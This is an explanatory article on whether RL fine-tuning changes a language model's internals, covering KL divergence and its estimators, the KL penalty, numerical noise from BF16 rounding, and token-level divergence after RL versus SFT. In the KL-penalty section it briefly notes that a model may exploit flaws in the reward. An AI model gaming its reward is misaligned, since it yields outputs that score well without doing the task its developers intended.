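# Does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning measurably change a model's internal representations? KL divergence and representation-drift measures

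## What is being compared, and what could count as an internal change?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding what it does well, without showing it what to do. Developers of large language models now routinely use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus (pretraining). RL raises scores in mathematics and programming, but its effect on the network's internals is less clear. Researchers can study that effect by comparing the model before and after RL, because a saved copy of the earlier model (a checkpoint) is usually available. Here, the *base model* is the checkpoint from which RL started, whether it had only been pretrained or had also learned to follow instructions. The *RL-tuned model* is the same network after RL.

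### From a context to a next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software repeatedly runs the model, draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the context.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers since Elhage and colleagues (2021) have spoken of a "residual stream". For one token, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the step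 from layer l to the next as

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Attentionₗ + MLPₗ

where r is the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind) works on each position by itself. After the last layer a single matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one.

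Training changes the weights, which are the numbers in all these matrices. The activations are the vectors that the network computes as it processes a text, and they depend on both the weights and the text.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the prompt is a school arithmetic problem. The model samples eight answers, and a program compares each final number with the known solution and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say two answers are right. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives each answer an "advantage", its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation: about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. In the simplified form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct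 Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give, the weights then move in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

Here G is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ, and π(yᵢ | q) is the probability the model assigns to that answer given question q. Training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, then repeats with fresh samples. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

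The program checks only the final number. In this simple form, the advantage applies to the whole answer, so a line break in a correct answer gets the same weight as the decisive calculation. If a study finds that RL changed a model's formatting, this equal weighting may be part of the reason.

RL in which a program scores the answers is called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) replaces the program with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that popularised RLHF, estimates advantages with another learned network, while GRPO uses the group average. PPO also clips updates that would change a token's probability too much at once. In the RLHF loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a frozen copy of the starting model also scores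 each answer, so that training can penalize drift from that model (the KL penalty).

RL fine-tuning is usually compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given example answers. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes SFT as maximising the log-probability of a fixed set of answers, and RL as maximising the expected reward of answers that the model itself samples. The text used in SFT comes from people or a stronger model, and the base model may be very unlikely to write it. Standard RL is on-policy, meaning that it trains on text the current model has just produced.

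### Four meanings of "changed inside"

A claim that RL changed a model internally can refer to its weights, its activations on a given text, its next-token distributions, or its mechanism, meaning the steps by which the network turns the context into the output.

If two models give different output distributions for the same text, their activations or unembedding matrices must differ, so their weights must differ too. But different weights or activations don't always produce different distributions. In a network whose units pass positive inputs through and block negative ones, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Similarly, an early layer can add a vector that a later layer subtracts, which changes the activations in between but not the prediction.

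It is harder to say whether RL has changed a model's mechanism. A base model asked for 17 × 24 might sometimes write a number at once and sometimes write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before adding them. The written steps lead to the right answer more often, so RL rewards them, and after training the model nearly always begins with the steps. Its weights have changed, and so has its distribution over the first token of the answer. But given the text "17 × 20 =", both models may put almost all their probability on 340, using the same internal multiplication. The route from question to answer would then be new in most cases, but the multiplication would be the same, and the model would just use it more often. Conversely, two models could write identical steps even if one reached 408 internally before writing the first step and the other needed the steps to reach it.

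In a study of OLMo-2-1B, some activations changed during RLVR, but a planted error remained about as easy to detect from them. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the instruction-tuned model through 13 RLVR checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted errors in correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to one number, and trained simple classifiers (probes) on the activations to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for that error scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, a spread within the margin of error. A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer token, but the same kind of probe was near chance at the intermediate reasoning steps.

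Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. That is a reasonable reading of their checkpoints, but the earliest is from step 200, and the pre-RL model is not included. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into recognisable features) on a different small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They found that about 86% of the total growth in the features that RL amplified came within the first 50 steps. A comparison that starts at step 200 could miss most of such a change. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not whether the network uses it.

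### Comparing a model with its own successor

It is hard to compare individual activations between two language models trained independently from scratch. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the residual stream has no preferred rotation before training. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would change the activations but not the predictions, although normalisation layers complicate this a little. Coordinate 700 in one model therefore has no particular relation to coordinate 700 in another.

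An RL-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations are identical on every text before the first update, and any later difference comes from training. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's, coordinate by coordinate, at the same layer and token. The shared starting point makes this comparison reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that every direction keeps its meaning through a long run. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on that shared starting point and instead compares the base model with its RL-tuned and SFT-tuned descendants using a set of features learned jointly for all of them.

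The subtraction also requires both models to read the same text, but they produce different texts when each generates its own answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, with a version they had trained by GRPO, on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The RL-tuned model typically opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and its answers averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the way to the RL-tuned model's 19.3%. Because attention draws on all earlier tokens, one different word at the start can alter every activation after it. Comparing activations while each model writes its own answer would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two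 texts.

In teacher forcing, a researcher feeds both models the same fixed text and records what each computes at every position from the same preceding tokens, whether or not it would have chosen them. Any difference in what they compute therefore comes from their weights. When Zhang and colleagues had both models score the same text as it was extended token by token, the models' top choices for the next token differed at only about 4% of positions.

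The method shows how far the models differ at each token, but not how these differences build up once a model continues from its own output. The choice of text also matters, because text written by the base model may never include the situations in which the RL-tuned model behaves differently.

### Does RL elicit abilities or add them?

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from a dispute over whether RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, or can give the model abilities it lacked.

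Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The base models for mathematics had only been pretrained, while those for code and images had been tuned further. The RL-tuned models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found, in a check of only two problems, that the base model gave high probability to answers the RL-tuned model had written. They concluded that RL had brought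 no fundamentally new reasoning patterns.

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k counts lucky answers. They required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, used another language model to judge the reasoning, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-tuned version of it. Under this stricter measure, the RL-tuned model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on easier benchmarks, and on Minerva it had none. They argue that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. They accept that this fails where a bad shortcut gives the right answer. However, luck is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's successes on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one valid line of reasoning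 for 24.

Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their model for longer than usual. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, the model kept improving on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others. Wen and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues saw new reasoning patterns emerge and acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues take a position between the camps, arguing that RL teaches new skills, which the model builds by combining old ones.

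More sampling will probably not end the argument. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in a strict sense every possible solution is already "in" the base model. Yue and colleagues grant that even random typing would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts. They can claim only that the base model succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and any such cut-off is a choice. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

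A falling pass@256 also does not show that the model learned nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so further training on it cannot raise that score but can still narrow the range of answers. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no observed successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

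Accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In a short run by Du and colleagues, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be inside the required wrapper to count, while use of the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy changed much less when answers counted with or without the wrapper. With 2,000 further steps, this second measure also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

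Models that work differently can get the same score, even when the score is valid. Krishnamurthy and colleagues invented an arithmetic task with two kinds of problem and used SFT to teach three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve it. One copy learned to reason forwards from the input, another backwards from the result, and the third learned both methods. All three scored about 80%. The forward copy was nearly perfect on one kind of problem and weak on the other, the reverse was true of the backward copy, and the third copy picked a method at random. After RL on harder problems, the third copy scored at least 95% because it had learned which method suited which problem. The other two knew only one method each and stalled at about 60% and 50%.

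## How is the KL divergence between the two models defined and estimated?

Two models with the same accuracy can give very different probabilities to the same next word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced in 1951, measures that difference. Researchers use it to measure how much RL has changed a language model's predictions, and developers use it during training to limit that change.

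### One next-token distribution

For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v. This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* describes it as an extra coding cost: how much longer messages from P become, on average, when the sender uses a code designed for Q.

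Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the RL-tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The *reverse* KL, KL(tuned || base), averages over the tokens the tuned model would write:

0.4 log(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = −0.224 + 0.458 + 0 = 0.234 nats

The *forward* KL, KL(base || tuned), averages over the tokens the base model would write, and comes to 0.208 nats.

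The two directions give nearly the same value here, but they differ widely when one model assigns almost no probability to a token that the other uses often. Suppose the base model opens its answers in two ways, equally often, and after RL it uses the first opening 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is then 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 2.76. If the second opening became rarer still, the forward KL would grow without limit, while the reverse KL could never exceed log 2, about 0.693. If instead the base model used the second opening 0.1% of the time and the tuned model used it half the time, the reverse KL would be 2.76 and the forward KL 0.69.

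Reverse KL is large when the tuned model writes text that the base model almost never wrote, and forward KL is large when the tuned model stops writing text that the base model often wrote. RL papers usually report reverse KL, which stays small if the tuned model keeps one of the base model's common kinds of output and drops the rest.

### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the answer is a sum over its tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives the resulting chain rule, in which the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the next-token KLs after every possible prefix, each weighted by the probability that the first model writes that prefix. To estimate the reverse KL, a researcher can therefore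 let the tuned model write answers, compute the next-token KL at each position, sum these within each answer and average over the answers.

Papers may report either the total KL divergence over an answer or the mean per token, and the two figures can differ greatly in size. If two models agree exactly at 980 positions of a 1,000-token answer and differ at the other 20 as in the three-token example, the total is 20 × 0.234, or about 4.7 nats, but the mean is only 0.0047 nats per token. A difference of 0.0047 nats at every position would give the same total and mean. The total also depends on the answer's length. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the RL-tuned model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, which would double the total at a constant divergence per token.

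A large gain in accuracy can require little KL. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and after RL the model writes only those correct answers, in the same proportions as before. Each of them is now four times as likely, so the reverse KL for the whole answer is log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the minimum needed to raise accuracy from 25% to 100%. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0014 nats per token. The forward KL would be infinite, because the tuned model never writes the base model's wrong answers.

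The next-token KL at a given position depends only on the two models and the preceding text, but an average over positions also depends on who wrote that text. If the tuned model reaches a situation in 90% of its answers and the base model in 5%, a disagreement there counts 18 times as much in an average over the tuned model's answers as in one over the base model's. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured divergence on answers written by the RL-tuned model, to see what the base model would have to change to produce those answers. Running both models on a textbook gives a valid measure of how they differ on that textbook, but it gives neither the forward nor the reverse KL between the models' own answers. Two published figures are comparable only if they average over the same kind of text.

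### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL over all possible answers, because there are infinitely many. The KL for a single position is a finite sum, but it needs both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and software often stores only the probability of the token that the model drew. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that need nothing more. For a token x drawn from the tuned model, let r = base(x)/tuned(x). Then

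k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition, before averaging. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, so it is unbiased, but single values are often negative and vary widely. Squaring removes the negative values and much of the variance, but introduces some bias. Schulman obtained k3 by adding r − 1 to k1. The average of r − 1 under the tuned model is Σ tuned(x) × [base(x)/tuned(x) − 1] = 1 − 1 = 0, so adding it leaves the estimate unbiased. It also partly cancels the variation in k1, since r − 1 is positive when k1 is negative. k3 is never negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

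The three-token example confirms this:

| Token | Chance of drawing it | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.234 | 0.273 | 0.234 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.700 | 0.154 | 0.098 |

The estimators k1 and k3 both average to the true KL divergence of 0.234, while k2 averages about 16% too high. Estimates from k3 vary only a seventh as much as those from k1.

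The difference in relative noise between k1 and k3 grows as the models get closer. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 independent draws with k1 and about 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2% in this test, but 25% when the true KL was 0.5. Schulman explains that KL and the average of k2 follow the same quadratic formula when two distributions are close, but differ more as the distributions move apart.

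All this assumes that the tokens come from the tuned model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative divergence, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction. In the three-token example, k3 averages 0.197 if the tokens come from the base model, while the two KL values are 0.234 and 0.208.

Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, and k3 is now widely used, but it can fail badly when RL has made a once-common choice very rare. Consider again the model that had two equally likely openings and now uses the first 99.9% of the time. k3 is 0.19 for the common opening and about 493 for the rare one. Nine times out of ten, a batch of 100 draws contains no example of the rare opening, and the estimate is then 0.19 when the true divergence is 0.69. k1 does much better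 here because its value for the common opening is 0.69.

Amini and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. They tuned a small GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews to write positive ones, using direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without an RL loop). The KL for a whole review was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from occasional negative reviews that were far more likely under the earlier model, which made r enormous. They attributed the bias to numerical instability in computing r. However, they calculated k3 from the ratio for the whole review, which is the product of the ratios for each token. RL software usually applies k3 to one token at a time, where r is seldom so extreme.

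Amini and colleagues propose another estimator, which they call Rao–Blackwellized after a classical theorem in statistics. It still samples the text, but at each position it computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. In the three-token example it would return 0.234 every time. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than k1. On the film reviews its standard deviation was 0.11. It adds little computation because the model already has to compute the full distribution to sample each token. Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with RL using this estimator for the KL term and another 18 using k1. Of the models with the best combinations of high reward and low KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

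When comparing two finished models, the natural choice is to calculate the KL divergence exactly at each position, or to estimate it with k1 or k3 if only the sampled tokens' probabilities were saved. The exact calculation removes the randomness of sampling the next token, but the text before it is still sampled, so the estimate needs enough answers to cover the situations in which the models differ.

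### Jensen–Shannon divergence and truncated vocabularies

KL is undefined, or infinite, when the first distribution gives some probability to a token and the second gives it none. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but truncating the distribution does. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales. With p = 0.7 in the three-token example, the base model keeps only A, while the tuned model keeps A and B. The reverse KL then contains the logarithm of B's probability under the tuned model divided by zero. Researchers often save only the most likely tokens to reduce memory use, which causes the same problem.

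The Qwen Pilot Team therefore used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares each model with the average of the two, M = ½ (base + tuned):

JS = ½ KL(base || M) + ½ KL(tuned || M)

M gives some probability to every token that either model might produce, so JS is always defined. At every token, M is at least half as large as either distribution, so the ratio of either distribution to M never exceeds 2 and JS never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 nats. This bound prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average, which can happen with KL. JS is also symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. But it barely distinguishes a large change from a much larger one.

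In the three-token example, JS is 0.054 nats, roughly a quarter of the KL in either direction. This ratio generally holds when two distributions are close, which helps when comparing a paper that reports JS with one that reports KL. Truncation can change the ratio. With p = 0.7, the same pair of models has a JS of 0.247. *Sparse but Critical* used truncated distributions for its main results, but the Qwen Pilot Team also tried other values of p and estimates of the full distributions, and the overall finding held.

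### The KL penalty

Many RL recipes include KL in the quantity that training maximises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the objective as

average reward − β KL(tuned || base)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Its purpose is to stop the model from drifting into odd language, exploiting flaws in the reward or forgetting what it knew.

A small KL after such training partly reflects the trainer's choice of β. In theory, the distribution that maximises this objective multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the question that the base model gets right a quarter of the time, the optimal model with β = 1 is right 48% of the time, and its KL from the base model is 0.12 nats. If only β changes, to 0.1, the optimal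 model is right more than 99.9% of the time and the KL is 1.38 nats.

The value of β alone doesn't show how strongly the penalty kept the model close to the base model, because some implementations subtract a KL estimate from the reward and others add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Shah and colleagues worked out the effect of each choice for on-policy training, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL on average. The gradient of k1 in the loss averages zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model towards the base model. Some runs with k1 in the loss became unstable, and runs with k3 in the reward collapsed.

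The original GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found this stable in training, even though its gradient is a biased estimate of the reverse KL gradient. Averaging their formula over the next token gives the gradient of the *forward* KL at each position. This penalty therefore discourages the model from lowering the probability of tokens that the base model favoured, which is a different constraint from the one in the objective above.

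Some newer recipes drop the KL penalty, including DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO (Hu, 2025, *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*). A small KL after a DAPO run is therefore better evidence that RL itself tends to make limited changes than a small KL after a run with the penalty. The Qwen Pilot Team found little divergence at most positions of a DAPO-trained model. This evidence is still somewhat confounded, since small learning rates and clipped updates also slow the model's drift. However, clipping is a much looser limit than the penalty because it compares the model with its own recent version, so many small steps can still carry it far from the base model.

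### The numerical noise floor

The same weights can give slightly different probabilities on the same text when different software runs them. RL systems commonly use one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. If the KL between two models is as small as the KL between two such programs running the same weights, it could come from differences in arithmetic alone.

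The differences arise from rounding. Most current systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. As a result, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 equals 1, because each small addition rounds away, while 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) equals 1.0078. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and programs add in different orders. They also round at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes how a program that merges two operations can keep the intermediate result at higher precision, while one that runs them separately rounds it in between.

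Even a single program can give different results for the same input. Willison (2025) quotes an article from Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of this variation to server load. A busier server processes more requests together, and the batch size changes the order in which it adds numbers.

Several groups have measured the size of the effect with weights held fixed:

| Source | Model | Programs compared | KL per token (nats) |
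|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | vLLM, Hugging Face | 0.00038 |
| Ke and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | vLLM, Hugging Face | 0.00065 |
| Ke and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | vLLM, Hugging Face | 0.00074 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | SGLang, Megatron | 0.00064 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SGLang, Megatron | 0.0015 |

The last two rows come from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They scored about 20 million tokens of mathematics answers and estimated the KL divergence with k3. Ke and colleagues used k1, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

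The answer with 20 changed positions has a KL divergence of 0.0047 nats per token, well above all of these figures. The jump from 25% to 100% accuracy corresponds to a divergence of 0.0014, which is only about two to four times the noise that Ke and colleagues measured and slightly below the noise in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A per-token mean could therefore miss a change that greatly alters the model's results, although the changed positions might still stand out individually.

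A more precise number format lowers the floor. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, but has more of them for precision and fewer for range, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the mismatch over a whole answer grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. *Relax* (2026), which describes an RL training system, reports that the average absolute gap in log-probability between its two programs fell from 0.0122 to 0.0016 for Qwen3-4B. This average is not a KL. If every token had a gap of 0.0122, the k2 formula would give a KL of only about 0.00007.

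The noise can do harm even when its average is low. In RL runs on four models, Ke and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then collapse under the default BF16 setup. Matching the rounding in only the part of the network that encodes token positions prevented the collapse in every run, though it reduced the measured KL by only 3% to 22% in the three models they checked. The noise can also grow during training. Qi and colleagues report that the mismatch rose before runs collapsed, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other, with identical weights, gave them a probability near 0. A noise floor measured on the base model may therefore be too low for the tuned one.

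The remedy is to run both models through the same program, with the same precision and batch sizes, and to check that the estimated KL divergence between a model and itself is zero. Ke and colleagues got exactly zero with one shared implementation whose sums don't depend on batch size. Passing this check doesn't rule out every numerical effect, because rounding errors will also differ between two models with slightly different weights.

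Rounding can change activations much more visibly in a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding error can determine which one runs. Ma and colleagues ran the generation and training programs with identical weights and found that 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When they recorded the router's choices during generation and reused them in the training program, the KL fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the level of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Without such a control, researchers comparing a mixture-of-experts model before and after RL could mistake these rounding effects for learned changes in its internals.

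## At which tokens do the two models' predictions differ?

A per-token mean can be the same whether a few tokens change a lot or many change slightly, so the Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model with its RL-tuned versions one position at a time. The team then swapped tokens between the models to see which differences affect accuracy.

### Divergence along an answer

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B. One RL-tuned version was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains training more tightly. Each RL-tuned model generated 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. The team then ran the base model on the same answers with teacher forcing and computed the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position.

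The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model's answers and more than 98% in the SimpleRL model's. This is not a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the training data differed and DAPO raised the model's accuracy from 8% to 45%, while SimpleRL's reached 26%. In a more controlled test, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data and varied only the upper clip, which limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20% instead of 28%, fewer positions changed, but the largest divergences were larger. The share of positions that changed was similarly small in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on graduate-level science questions.

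Some of the zeros come from top-p truncation with p = 0.7. Suppose the base model gives one token 75% and another 25%, and the RL-tuned model gives them 99% and 1%. Both truncated distributions then contain only the first token, so their JS divergence is zero, while that of the full distributions is 0.077 nats. The sparsity also held for estimates of the full distributions, so truncation doesn't explain it, though it probably affects the percentages.

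On average, divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. The early peak fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that one opening word could account for about a third of an RL-tuned model's gain. Individual answers were much less regular than the average, with large divergences scattered throughout.

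Function words, reasoning terms and some fragments of equations were common at high-divergence positions, while numerals and operators were common at low-divergence ones. Divergence depends more on the context in which the model generates a word than on the word itself. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet divergence was low at most of its occurrences.

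The team also scored earlier checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter DAPO run on the final model's answers. Divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the few percent of positions where it was already largest.

### New tokens or reordered candidates?

At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the team compared the two models' lists of likely tokens. For lists of two or more tokens, the SimpleRL model shared over 80% of its tokens with the base model on average, and the DAPO model shared slightly fewer. At about 30% of these positions, both models ranked the same token first and differed only in how much probability they gave it. The RL-tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

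*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much the same for several other pairs of models. RL changed the ranking at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and nearly all the tokens it promoted were already in the base model's top five.

At about 5% of high-divergence positions, the DAPO model's most likely token had a probability below 1% in the base model. This almost never happened with SimpleRL. Such tokens are rare, but an answer with 200 high-divergence positions would contain about ten of them, and the Qwen Pilot Team accepts that they may matter for reasoning.

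They were also more common with the looser upper clip, which may be because it lets an unlikely token become likely in fewer rounds of updates. If every round raised a token's probability by the full 20%, a token that started at 1% would need 22 rounds to reach 50%. At the looser clip's 28% per round, it would need 16.

These results support the view that RL mostly selects among options the base model already had, but only at the level of single tokens. If a solution depends on ten particular choices, and the base model makes each of them 20% of the time, it will make all ten about once in ten million attempts. Each token can therefore be plausible under the base model even though it would almost never write the whole solution.

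### The same measures after supervised fine-tuning

To check whether any fine-tuning would produce such sparse changes, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples answered by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The SFT model diverged from the base model at many more positions in its answers than the RL model did. Divergence again peaked at the start but stayed higher throughout than after RL. The SFT model also shared fewer candidate tokens with the base model and more often gave high probability to tokens that the base model had rated unlikely. *SRFT* (2025) describes a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which most changes in token probability were close to zero after RL and much larger after SFT.

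Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used token ranks for a similar comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on mathematics problems. The RL run used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, while the SFT runs trained the model to reproduce correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. They then generated an answer with the tuned model and ran the base model on the same text. Each token's rank shift is the difference between its positions in the two models' lists of possible next tokens, ordered by probability.

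The average rank shift was 0.98 after RL and 10.6 after SFT on solutions written without an extended "thinking" phase. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the RL-tuned model and 0.372 for the same SFT-tuned model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the values were 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT. SFT on mathematics therefore substantially changed predictions on a task that has little to do with mathematics.

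Huan and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. For an algebra puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank after RL, including "define", "add" and "number", compared with 390 after SFT. For a resignation email, 14 tokens changed rank after RL and 158 after SFT. The SFT model's shifted tokens for the email included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem.

These are counts, not shares, so longer answers could account for part of the gap. Rank shifts also miss changes in confidence that leave the order intact, such as when the top token's probability rises from 50% to 99%. A more general problem is that both studies scored each tuned model on its own text. The SFT models had learned another model's style, so the base model may assign low probability to their tokens at many positions. Scoring all the models on the same answers would be a fairer test.

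### Confident and uncertain predictions

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.693 nats when two tokens have half each. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings and parts of mathematical expressions had some of the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the reasoning can go in several directions there.

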